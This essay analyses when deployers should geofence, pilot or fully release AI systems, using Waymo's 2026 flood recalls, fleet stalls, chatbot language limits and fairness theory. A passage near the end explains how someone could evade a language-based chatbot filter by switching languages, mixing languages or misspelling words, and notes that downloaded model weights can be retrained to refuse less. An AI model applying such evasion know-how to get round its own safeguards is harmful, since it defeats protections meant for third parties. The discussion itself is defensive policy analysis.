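A deployer that closes a setting still has to keep its system out of it. This is easy when the setting is a city, because a robotaxi company can send no cars there. It is harder when the setting is a flooded road that was dry an hour ago, or a language that people mix with another mid-sentence. Limits like these work only if the system or its operator notices them in time and responds correctly. In 2026, floods tested Waymo's limits several times.

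### From San Antonio to Atlanta

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. The flood washed it into Salado Creek (Texas Public Radio, 2026). Nobody was hurt. The car remained in the creek for days, according to KSAT's *Waymo issues software recall for all its vehicles* (2026).

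The San Antonio car detected the floodwater but did not stop, so a better flood detector would not have been enough. The recall report published by NHTSA says that cars with the defect "may slow but not stop" for such water on higher-speed roads. The European rules for the edge of an operational design domain require a vehicle to detect that a condition no longer holds and then come to a standstill.

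Waymo tightened its limits the same day, using weather-related controls and map changes to rule out more of the times and places in which a car might meet a flooded, higher-speed road. All 3,791 vehicles received these restrictions on 20 April. Four days later, the company's safety board decided on a recall. The recall report lists the restrictions as an interim remedy, with the final one still in development. They were meant to keep cars away from floods, and nothing in the report suggests that they changed how a car would respond to one.

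Some press accounts blur the difference between a geofence and a software repair. The Next Web's *Waymo's robotaxis keep driving into floods* describes a "software patch" that Waymo sent out in May and that failed within two weeks. The term is understandable, since new maps have to be sent to the cars, but the recall report dates the change to 20 April and describes a narrower scope of operation. The change that failed was therefore a geofence, and the final repair had not yet been tried.

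On 20 May an empty Waymo drove onto a flooded street in Midtown Atlanta and got stuck. It stayed there for about an hour until the water went down and a person could drive it away (Carscoops' *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Can’t Stop Diving Into Floods*). Waymo uses National Weather Service alerts to plan its operations, but the car reached the water before the service had issued any flash flood alert (TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*). The reports don't give the street's speed limit, so this may not have been the exact defect in the recall.

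Waymo then began pausing service across whole cities. Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo robotaxis' weather challenges prompt service pause in four cities*, listed Atlanta, San Antonio, Dallas and Houston. TTNews also listed Austin, and by 25 May Semafor reported six cities in total. The pauses had different causes. San Antonio had been without rides since April, and Waymo paused service in Atlanta after the stuck car and in Dallas and Houston as a precaution ahead of forecast storms, as Quartz (2026) reported.

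It is unclear whether Waymo has released its final fix for flooded roads. In a letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA told Waymo to file an amended report describing the remedy. Redwood City Pulse reported in June that Waymo was still working on a more comprehensive fix. Waymo did file a description of the remedy for its separate recall over freeway construction zones. According to that report (NHTSA, 2026), the company began installing new software on 16 June to recognise those zones better and slow down in them. There seems to be no equivalent public account for floods. Even a filed remedy does not guarantee a lasting fix, since Waymo's cars were entering freeway closures again by November.

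### A safe road at the wrong hour

A map works well as a limit when the hazard stays in one place. The San Antonio road was fine on most days, and it belonged on the map. It became dangerous because water rose quickly in low-lying parts of the city that day. FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars* says rain gauges and storm reports confirmed the rapid rise.

Suppose a road floods for 10 hours a year. Removing it from the map would prevent every accident in its floodwater, but would also rule out the 8,750 hours when the road is safe. Closing the road only when it is likely to flood keeps nearly all of those safe hours, but the limit is then only as reliable as the signal that triggers it.

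| Signal | Typical warning | How it can fail | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storm forecast | Hours or days | The streets stay dry, or the operator waits too long | Bay Area, November 2026 |
| Official flood alert | Minutes to hours | The water comes first | Atlanta, May 2026 |
| Trouble reported by other cars | Minutes | Some cars are already stuck | San Francisco, 18 November 2026 |
| The car's own sensors | Seconds | The car stops in traffic, or doesn't stop | San Antonio, April 2026 |

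An operator needs enough warning to get its cars off the road before a flood. If a ride lasts up to 40 minutes and the empty car needs another 15 to reach safe parking, the company has to stop accepting rides about an hour before the flood. An alert that comes 20 minutes ahead protects people who haven't booked yet, but some cars will still be carrying passengers when the water rises. The company could end those rides early, but that would leave passengers on the pavement in a downpour.

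Forecasts and alerts probably tend to miss the same floods, because a sudden, very local downpour is hard to forecast and also leaves little time for an alert. Using both therefore helps less than it would if their misses were independent, in which case two signals that each miss 10% of floods would together miss only 1%. For sudden, local floods, the last safeguard is the car's own response to water, which failed in San Antonio.

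Suspending service whenever it might rain hard would avoid the problem, but it would make the taxi service unreliable in Houston or Atlanta. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina who studies automated driving, told TTNews that a pause was right in the short term, but that robotaxis have to cope with bad weather in the long term "because the world also needs to function in inclement weather". He expects Waymo to need much more data from such conditions, probably collected with a person at the wheel.

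### Two pauses in the Bay Area

Official alerts can work well as a trigger for pausing service. On Christmas Day 2025, Waymo paused its San Francisco service because of a flash flood warning and resumed after the warning (Small, 2025, *Waymo Shut Down San Francisco Robotaxis on Christmas*).

The storm of 18 November 2026 went much worse, though it was no surprise. Waymo said it had tracked the storm for hours and scaled back before it stopped the service shortly after 11 a.m., according to Focal News' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets* (2026). By then several cars were in trouble:

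- At about 10:20 a.m., a car stopped in front of water spouting from manholes on Oak Street and blocked one of the few passable lanes (Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*).
- At about the same time, a passenger named Edward Frazer posted that he had spent an hour and a half in a Waymo that had pulled over more than ten times, and that he could no longer reach support.
- On Fell Street, three specialists spent half an hour trying to move Amy Gutierrez's car to the right-hand lane from a distance. Her account, from the San Francisco Chronicle, appears in Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026).
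- Another car broke down or stalled at Bayshore Boulevard and Industrial Street (The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service* (2026)).

Frazer's ride must have begun before 9 a.m., more than two hours before the pause. We don't know when his car first pulled over, but ten stops on one trip strongly suggest that a taxi has reached the limit of what it can handle. A company could turn this into a rule, for example by closing a district once three cars there have each stopped twice for water within half an hour. Waymo may already have such a rule, but if so, it reacted too slowly that morning.

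These cars at least stopped for the water, unlike the one in San Antonio. But the recall concerned higher-speed roads, and these cars were on city streets, where they may always have stopped, so their stopping doesn't show that the final flood fix is in place.

Service resumed the next day, and Waymo acted much earlier for the next storm. On Sunday 22 November it announced a pause from 4 a.m. on Monday, citing severe forecasts, exceptionally high tides and public safety advice (ABC News). Heavy rain was not due until Tuesday, according to the AI-assisted report *Waymo Pauses San Francisco Service Due To King Tides* (NewsTalk 600 KCOL, 2026).

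The early pause took Waymo's cars off the road on Monday, the day San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, recommended for errands and holiday travel before the storm. The pause is partly defensible because forecasters expected high tides to cause coastal flooding from Monday, even without the rain.

Pausing the fleet early is still the easiest limit to enforce, because parked cars don't have to recognise deep water or find somewhere to stop. But the operator has to act on a probability. If Waymo paused whenever forecasters gave a 20% chance of flooded streets, about four in five of those pauses would be unnecessary. The storm of 18 November shows the opposite risk, which is keeping too many cars on the road despite a good forecast.

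### When every car stops

When the Waymo stopped on Oak Street, it reduced its own risk but raised the risk for drivers behind it. It took up one of the shallower lanes, and the Chronicle reported that other drivers had to veer into deeper water to get round it. Stopping is a sensible way to reach a minimal risk condition for one car on a quiet street, where a stationary car is unlikely to hurt anyone.

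The harm grows faster than the number of stopped cars. One narrows a road, but two side by side can close it. Traffic then backs up through the nearest junctions and traps other robotaxis and the crews coming to move the first ones. Fire engines and ambulances have to use the same streets, often during the same storm.

The San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025 shows how a fleet can stall even when each car follows a reasonable procedure. A fire at an electrical substation darkened the traffic lights (Particle.news' *Waymo Pauses San Francisco Robotaxis During Flash Flood Warning, Resumes Service*). The cars' requests for human confirmation piled up, and the Chronicle, as quoted by Slashdot, reported 1,600 stalled cars.

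A simple model shows why this can happen so suddenly. Suppose each car needs confirmation once every 25 minutes of driving, and 20 staff each answer one request a minute.

- A fleet of 400 cars makes 16 requests a minute. The staff can answer 20, so the cars hardly have to wait.
- A fleet of 1,000 cars makes 40 requests a minute at first, so a backlog forms. Waiting cars make no new requests, and the backlog stops growing once 500 cars are waiting and the other 500 are making 20 requests a minute. Each car then waits about 25 minutes.

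A company that tested the procedure with 400 cars would have seen almost no delay, but with 1,000 cars, half the fleet would be blocking the streets. In this model, the problem would be solved if each car asked half as often, because 1,000 cars would then make 20 requests a minute in total. Small reports that Waymo said after the power cut that it would update its cars to perform better in outages.

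The time each request takes matters just as much. If every car needed half an hour of help, as Gutierrez's did, the same 20 people could free only 40 cars an hour. Frazer guessed that he couldn't reach support because too many people were calling at once. He may have been right, but the staff who talk to passengers may not be the ones who help the cars, so his experience doesn't prove the same bottleneck had returned.

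A limit on the number of cars might address these problems, while limits on where they may go don't. Small quotes Jeffrey Tumlin, who used to run San Francisco's transport agency, telling CNBC that regulators should ask how many autonomous vehicles are reasonable "by time of day, by geography and weather". A city might, for example, accept 1,000 robotaxis on a dry day and 300 in a storm. The right numbers would depend on how many stuck cars the company could free at once. To find out, the company could run a drill that simulates a blackout across the whole fleet, send the cars' requests to its real staff and time their answers.

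Such a cap has to take effect early. California's new rules let emergency officials order a company to direct its cars out of an area, but a car waiting for help at a dark junction can't leave. An order issued after the streets have jammed may only add to the queue of requests for help.

A failure like the one that stopped at least 100 Baidu taxis in Wuhan is harder to guard against. No storm or power cut was reported, so a limit by weather or place would not have prevented it. We don't know from public accounts what failed, so we can't tell which safeguard would have worked. A smaller fleet would have blocked fewer roads. It would also help if each car could reach the kerb without the servers, network or software that had failed, though that is difficult if the fault is in the driving software.

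### Can software tell which language it is reading?

A chatbot limited by language can decline a request without blocking traffic, as a stopped vehicle might, but it has to recognise the language first. Software does this well for long passages in major languages, and some scripts make it very easy. Kannada has its own script, so a few letters are nearly always enough to tell it from Hindi. Maithili is much easier to confuse with Hindi because the two usually share a script.

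Good test scores can be misleading for rare languages. In *Language ID in the Wild*, Caswell, Breiner and colleagues (2020) trained language identifiers on up to 1,629 languages. The identifiers did well on test sentences, but when the researchers used them to collect text from the web and had people check the labels, only around 5% of the text collected for many less-resourced languages was in the right language. Identifiers have improved since 2020, and web pages are messier than most questions to a chatbot, but part of the cause is simple arithmetic that would affect a chatbot too.

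Suppose a company wants to block Igala, and one message in 10,000 is in Igala. Its language identifier catches 99% of those messages and mislabels one in 1,000 of the others as Igala. Out of a million messages, it would correctly block 99 and wrongly block about 1,000, so only about 9% of the blocked messages would be in Igala. For even half of its blocks to be correct, it could mislabel only about one in 10,000 of the messages in other languages.

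The company has other clues, such as the language of the person's phone and of earlier messages. It can also ask, with a message such as "Are you writing in Igala? My answers may be unreliable." If the guess is wrong, the user can dismiss the message with one tap. This is another reason to prefer warnings to blocks where errors are only a nuisance.

Text that mixes languages is a problem even for a perfect language identifier, because it may have no single right label. A Kannada speaker might type "Ee contract-ge naanu sign maadbeka?" ("Should I sign this contract?"). Two of the words are English and all are in Latin letters, so a check for Kannada script would find nothing. Blocking only messages that are mostly Kannada would let people avoid the limit by adding English, but blocking any message containing Kannada would turn away someone who pastes an address in Bengaluru into an English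 letter.

A limit on incoming messages also misses some of what the system writes. Someone can ask in English for a letter in Kannada, so the language the system handles less reliably appears only in the reply. The company would have to check replies as well as requests.

Dialects are harder still to identify, because most identifiers have no label for them. An identifier with labels for 200 languages divides its probability among those 200, even when the right answer isn't among them. It might give a message in Jamaican Patois an 85% chance of being English because every other option fits worse. Raising the confidence threshold would not reliably catch such messages. Adding a Patois label would help with some, but many speakers move between Patois and standard English within a conversation, so there is often no clear boundary to detect.

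For speech, a deployer could ignore dialect and transfer a call to a person whenever the recogniser's confidence drops or the caller has to repeat something twice. This would also help a General American speaker on a bad line, but it would miss calls that the recogniser misrecognises with high confidence.

These leaks matter more when someone is deliberately trying to evade the limits. A farmer who wants a reliable answer has no reason to disguise his language, and will usually choose the right one from a menu. Someone looking for help with a weapon can try Somali, then a mixture of Somali and English, then Somali with odd spellings, until one version gets past the language identifier. Limits by language can therefore work reasonably well for keeping people from a bad service, but they are weak protection against deliberate misuse. To guard against misuse, the deployer needs to check what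 a request is about, in any language.

### Models that anyone can download

Waymo could restrict 3,791 cars in a day because it owned all of them. According to the recall report, there were no outside owners to notify. A company that publishes a model's weights, the internal numbers that make it work, gives up this control. If Meta discovered that Llama was dangerous in Somali, it could publish a safer version and ask people to switch, but it could not change or withdraw copies they had already downloaded.

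A filter supplied with the model doesn't solve this, because anyone running a copy can leave the filter out. They can also train the model to refuse less, so a safeguard inside the weights is not secure either. A licence that forbids use in certain languages might influence a hospital or a bank, which employ lawyers and have reputations to protect, but it would do little to stop someone already planning a crime.

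The practical limit therefore has to come from whoever builds a product on the model. A clinic in Minneapolis with many Somali patients could use a public model in English and send Somali messages to an interpreter. That would protect the clinic's patients, whatever other people did with their own copies. But the clinic would have to know that the model is weak in Somali, and the model's publisher is often better placed to test that. If the publisher can't recall the model, it has to test before release, because any fault it finds later will persist for as long as people keep using the old version.

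## Who pays for errors and who pays for waiting

A test can show how often a system fails in a weak setting, but a deployer also has to decide whether people there would be better off with it. That depends on how much the system helps when it works, how much harm a failure does, and how often people's present arrangements fail. One rule combines these:

net value of a use = V − (p − q)H

- V is the benefit of a use, compared with what people would use instead and leaving failures aside.
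- p is the system's failure rate in that setting.
- q is the failure rate of what people would use instead.
- H is the harm that one failure does.

Offering the system in a setting does more good than harm if p − q is below V/H.

### The three policies in numbers

Suppose V = 1, H = 20 and the alternative never fails (q = 0). The system is then worth using wherever it fails less than 5% of the time. A strong setting has 90% of use and a failure rate of 1%, so each use there gains 1 − 0.01 × 20 = 0.8 on average. A weak setting has the other 10% and a failure rate of 8%, so each use there loses 0.6 on average.

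In every 1,000 uses, uniform release gains 720 units in the strong setting and loses 60 in the weak one, an average of +0.66 per use. That average looks good to a deployer that never splits it by setting. Geofencing avoids the loss and raises the average to +0.72.

Now suppose that people in the weak setting already rely on something that fails 6% of the time. The new system fails 2 percentage points more often, so each use there has a net benefit of 1 − 0.02 × 20 = 0.6. Geofencing is now the wrong choice, even though the new system's failure rate hasn't changed.

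| Policy | Average if q = 0 everywhere | Average if q = 6% in the weak setting |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform release | +0.66 | +0.78 |
| Geofencing | +0.72 | +0.72 |
| Pilot on 5% of the weak setting's use | +0.717 | +0.723 |
| Release to nobody | 0 | 0 |

Most tests of AI systems measure only the system's failure rate (p), but the failure rate of the alternative (q) can decide whether release is justified. In the Thai eye-screening programme, Google's system missed sight-threatening cases at a rate 6 percentage points lower than retina specialists did. When a system fails less often than the alternative, greater harm per failure (H) strengthens the case for release, so severe harm alone does not justify a geofence.

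A pilot loses little if q = 0. Five uses in every 1,000 lose 3 units in total, or 0.003 per use of the whole service. If the pilot helps the developer cut the failure rate to 2%, opening the whole weak setting gains 60 units per period. One period of full service would then make up the losses from twenty periods of testing. Even with a one-in-ten chance of success, the expected gain would cover those losses after ten periods.

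If q = 6%, the same pilot loses value by keeping people waiting. Each period, its five uses gain 3 units, but the other 95 uses in the weak setting forgo 57. Twenty periods of testing then lose 1,140 units to delay, compared with 60 units lost to errors when q = 0. A deployer can measure q without releasing anything, so it should do so before deciding how long a pilot will last.

### What the rule leaves out

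The rule adds up benefits and harms without regard to who receives them or whether those people agreed. A passenger who accepts a 1% risk counts the same as one who got no warning. A deployer can include bystanders in H, but it hears mainly from its customers, so it will probably give bystanders too little weight.

Lost trust is hard to attribute to a single use. A patient who gets one dangerous answer may ignore the next ten good ones, and hearing about it may put off people in settings where the system works well. H can also rise with the number of failures, as it does when stalled cars block a road.

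Repair costs money too. If cutting the failure rate from 8% to 2% cost 6,000 units, a gain of 60 units per period would take 100 periods to cover that cost. If the weak setting had only 1% of use, covering it would take 1,000 periods. A company may then leave the setting closed even though it knows how to fix the system.

The first estimate of the harm from these errors may also be too low. *Toward Equitable Speech Recognition*, a 2026 dissertation, reports on two speech recognisers that its author adapted to five endangered languages. Both still handled features such as tone and consonant length poorly, and the overall error rates hid this.

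### Who tests for whom

People in a pilot bear its errors, while others also benefit from what the company learns. *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining* (Baek and Farias, 2021) studies how to divide such losses between groups. It proves that the methods with the lowest total loss can be extremely unfair, because they put the testing on whichever group has the least to lose.

Suppose a company wants to try a new translation system. Its current systems get 60% of sentences right in Hausa and 80% in Spanish, and the new one will turn out to get 50% right in both. Assume, as the simplest model in the paper does, that a result for one group also holds for the other, and that 100 test sentences are enough to show how accurate the new system is. Testing on Hausa speakers causes 10 extra errors, while testing on Spanish speakers causes 30. The plan with the fewest extra errors therefore gives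 all of them to Hausa speakers, who already have the worse service.

Baek and Farias propose comparing each group's errors with those it would have borne if it had tested alone. They divide the tests to maximise the product of the groups' reductions in errors, a solution the mathematician John Nash devised for bargaining. If Hausa speakers do *a* of the 100 tests, they avoid 10 − 0.1*a* errors and Spanish speakers avoid 0.3*a*. The product is highest at *a* = 50, so each group does half. This causes 20 errors in total, compared with a minimum of 10 and the 40 that separate testing would cause. With real data on doses of the blood thinner warfarin, Baek and Farias found that this approach balanced the reductions between groups with only a small increase in total errors.

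Test results in Spanish may not predict how well a system works in Hausa, so a company has less choice about where to test. It is more realistic to expect one place to bear risks for another's benefit when the AI is unreliable in both for similar reasons. For example, riders in the first snowy city to get driverless taxis take risks that make the service safer in the next one. The company could compensate those riders with free rides, but that would not compensate pedestrians, who also face the risk.

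### Three standards of fairness

Utilitarians favor the policy with the highest total benefit, which is itself a view about fairness. The worst-off standard, or maximin, ranks policies by how well the worst-off people do. The no-harm standard rules out any policy that leaves a group worse off than before.

In the example with q = 0, geofencing is better than uniform release by all three standards. The standards give different results when no geofence would work and the deployer must release the system everywhere or nowhere. Releasing it everywhere gains 720 units and loses 60, so it has the better average, but it fails the other two standards because people in the weak setting are worse off. In that case, Vandersluis and Savulescu (2024), in *The selective deployment of AI in healthcare*, would delay a medical system until it worked reasonably well for the groups it might harm.

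The philosopher John Rawls defended the worst-off standard by imagining people who choose the rules of their society without knowing what place they will have in it. He thought they would guard against the worst place. *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning* (2024) notes that the philosopher Robert Nozick found this too risk-averse. Someone with a 90% chance of being in the strong setting might well accept the gamble if a failure meant wasting an hour, but not if it meant losing a limb.

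Parfit (1995), in *Equality or Priority?*, describes a compromise called the Priority View, on which a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. The view sets no exact weight. If each unit in the weak setting counted double, release would still be better, by 720 to 120. Withholding the system would be better only if the losses counted more than twelve times as much.

The worst-off standard also depends on how the deployer defines its groups. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) points out that a policy aimed at the worst-off group will miss the worst-off individuals if they belong to a group that does well on average. A company that compared whole languages would rank English speakers among the best served and overlook speakers of Jamaican Patois who had picked "English" from the language menu.

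Developers can apply the standard during training as well. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, give an algorithm that retrains a model repeatedly, each time putting more weight on the groups with high error rates. This counters the tendency of ordinary training to neglect rare conditions. Suppose a developer can choose between three models for the two settings above:

| Model | Error in strong setting | Error in weak setting | Average error |
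|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 8% | 1.7% |
| B | 2% | 5% | 2.3% |
| C | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Model A has the lowest average error. Models B and C have the same error rate for their worst-off group, and only C has equal error rates across groups. But C is no better than B for anyone and worse for most people. Diana and colleagues show that, in general, no group does worse when a model minimises the worst-off group's error than when it equalises error rates. They also offer a method that minimises average error while keeping every group's error below a chosen limit. With a limit of 6%, that method would give B.

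The no-harm standard in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) requires that no group face a higher risk than it did with a baseline model. This is a sensible test for an update but a poor one for a first release, because it compares a model with another model and not with having no model. If version one fails 8% of the time in the weak setting and version two fails 7%, version two passes even if people there would be better off with neither.

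Life before release is a better baseline, but even a geofenced release can leave people worse off than they were before. If robotaxis put most human taxi drivers out of business, people may be unable to find a taxi on days when snow keeps the robotaxis parked. The no-harm standard would also forbid the pilot in the example unless the deployer compensated the people in it. Compensation would cost only 3 units per period, but it could not make up for a death.

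### Withholding a system from everyone

Choosing model C over model B would be levelling down, which means making some people worse off for the sake of equality without making anyone better off. Parfit's Levelling Down Objection is that anyone who thinks inequality is bad in itself must accept that blinding everyone who can see would be in one way an improvement, even though it would do nothing for the blind. Parfit contrasts this with moving one eye from a sighted twin to a blind twin, which would help the blind twin.

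Most egalitarians also care about how well off people are, so they can say that levelling down is wrong overall. *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* argues that they can resist the objection without seriously revising their view. Other egalitarians object to inequality only when somebody wrongly causes it, and they have no reason to welcome levelling down. They care whether a company could not get data for a setting where its system is weak or never paid for it.

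Equality alone would be a poor guide to releasing AI systems. When q = 6% in the weak setting, before release people there lose 0.06 × 20 = 1.2 units per use to failures, while people in the strong setting lose nothing. Uniform release moves the weak setting to −0.6 and the strong setting to +0.8. Both groups are better off, by 0.6 and 0.8 units respectively, but the gap between them grows from 1.2 to 1.4.

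Software for making AI fairer often works by narrowing gaps in performance between groups. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, ran examples from two popular toolkits and found that the toolkits reached equality partly by making results worse for the better-served group. Developers often report only the remaining gap, so readers can't tell which group's results got worse. Mittelstadt and colleagues would instead set a minimum level of performance for every group.

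Equal coverage can also do harm. In an example from *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), leaving a patient untreated has an expected value of −0.4. Treatment has a value of 0 without side effects and −0.8 with them, so it is worthwhile only if side effects are less likely than not. A hospital that had to treat the same share of two groups might treat minority patients whom it would probably harm and turn away majority patients whom it would probably help. A company that aimed to serve the same share of people in every region could make the same mistake.

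Vandersluis and Savulescu apply the levelling-down objection to a University of Cambridge tool that predicts how breast cancer patients will do under different treatments. Its developers built it on data from almost a million women and left men out, because there is about one male case for every hundred female cases and the disease behaves differently in men. Offering the tool to men could have led to bad treatment decisions, and withholding it from women would not have helped any man.

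Vandersluis and Savulescu's second, harder case is DermAssist, a Google app that identifies skin conditions. Google trained its model on 16,530 samples, of which only 46 came from people with the darkest skin type. Google said it gathered more data before launch, but nobody has published figures on how the app performed in use. Vandersluis and Savulescu argue that if the app helped dark-skinned users overall despite more false alarms, Google should offer it to everyone, with accuracy figures for each group. If it did them more harm than good, they see a strong case for offering it only to light-skinned users while Google urgently collected data. They would respond to past injustice mainly in other ways, such as easier access to specialists.

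Many people will find that uncomfortable, and not only because of who waits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egalitarianism* (2025) describes a school of thought in which equality is more about how people relate to each other than about their shares of goods. Closing a taxi service in snow treats everyone in the city alike, but an app that turns people away for their skin colour can make them feel like second-class citizens, even if the app would have worked badly for them. An explanation and a date for inclusion would help, but probably wouldn't remove the insult.

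People whom an AI system excludes also need another way to get care. *Generalization* (Goetz, Seedat and colleagues, 2024) calls for doctors to see these patients so that they receive an equivalent standard of care. Where there aren't enough doctors, exclusion leaves patients with less care.

Delay can give a company a reason to fix settings where its product works poorly, so it is not always levelling down. Vandersluis and Savulescu concede that companies might neglect minorities if they could launch a version for the majority and promise the rest later. They want regulators to check that there is a good scientific reason for leaving a group out and that the company keeps to its plan for including it. Without such checks, holding back the whole product may be the only pressure that works, although everyone who could have used it in the meantime has to go without it.

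### Features that favour each policy

Few deployers can put exact numbers into the rule, but they usually know something about the features in this table.

| Feature | Favours geofencing | Favours staged rollout | Favours uniform release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of a failure | Severe | Severe, but a person can step in | Mild |
| Reversibility | The harm is permanent | The deployer can stop before much harm occurs | The user can undo the harm |
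| Visibility of failures | Nobody would notice them | The deployer can measure them | The user can see them |
| Alternative | Good | Unknown | Poor or none |
| Enforceability | The system can detect the boundary | The deployer can choose who takes part | People can easily get round a limit |

Suppose a ride in snow is worth $5 more to the passenger in a driverless taxi than with a human driver, and a serious crash does $10 million of harm. V/H is then one in two million, so driverless taxis can have at most one more serious crash per two million rides than human drivers have in the same snow. If human drivers have one per million rides, the limit for driverless taxis is 1.5 per million. By the rule of three, showing that they meet this limit takes 2 million rides in snow without a serious crash.

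No company could collect that much evidence before release. The harm is also permanent and falls partly on people outside the car, while riders have a decent alternative to the service. These are reasons to close the service in snow and gather evidence with specialists at the wheel. Crashes are easy to notice, so the company should learn something from each stage. It can enforce the limit fairly easily when snow is forecast, though Waymo's flood suspensions show that bad weather can arrive before the warning.

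Failures are harder to see in a clinic's transcription tool, which drafts a doctor's notes from a recording of the appointment. The doctor saves time, but the patient suffers if the doctor misses a wrong dose in the draft. Suppose 2% of drafts for patients with a certain accent contain a serious error, and the doctor catches 90% of these before signing. The final error rate is 0.2%, compared with perhaps 0.1% when doctors write their own notes, so the tool adds 0.1 percentage points. If the benefit per use is V = 1 and the harm per serious error is H = 500, each use gains 1 − 0.001 × 500 = 0.5. If a busy doctor catches only half the errors, the final rate is 1% and each use loses 3.5.

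The value of the tool depends on how carefully doctors check its output, and a pilot that measured only whether doctors liked it would not show this. A staged rollout would work if patients agreed to it and people transcribed a sample of recordings for each accent. Those transcripts would still not show the effort that some patients put into changing how they speak.

The clinic could also be more cautious where the tool is weaker. *Levelling up as a fair solution in AI enabled cancer screening* recommends making a system more sensitive for a group whose cancers it tends to miss, despite more false alarms, if follow-up is low-risk and a person reviews the results. Similarly, the tool could prompt the doctor to confirm every dose for patients whose accent it transcribes badly. If that takes too long, the clinic can turn the tool off for these patients and give them longer appointments, using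 some of the time the tool saves elsewhere.

For a general chatbot, H depends on the question. Suppose it answers 20% of questions in Hausa wrongly, and people would otherwise be wrong 10% of the time. With V = 1, each use gains 0.5 for everyday questions (H = 5) but loses 4 for medical questions (H = 50). Blocking Hausa would stop both kinds of use. The block would also be easy to get round, and many people who obeyed it would have no good alternative. This favours releasing the chatbot in every language, with warnings and limits on high-risk subjects.

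Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that speakers of less-resourced languages get both more harmful answers and less useful help. Their main figures come from a 2024 study of GPT-4, so the figures are a poor guide to today's leading models. The researchers also warn that refusals can drive people to less regulated services, so a deployer that blocks a subject should consider what its users will turn to instead.

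When someone wants help to hurt others, the rule should not count the user's benefit towards V, and all the harm falls on strangers. A company might argue that q is high because the same person could get the answer from a rival's chatbot, so its own model adds little harm. But if every company reasoned that way, none would fix the problem.
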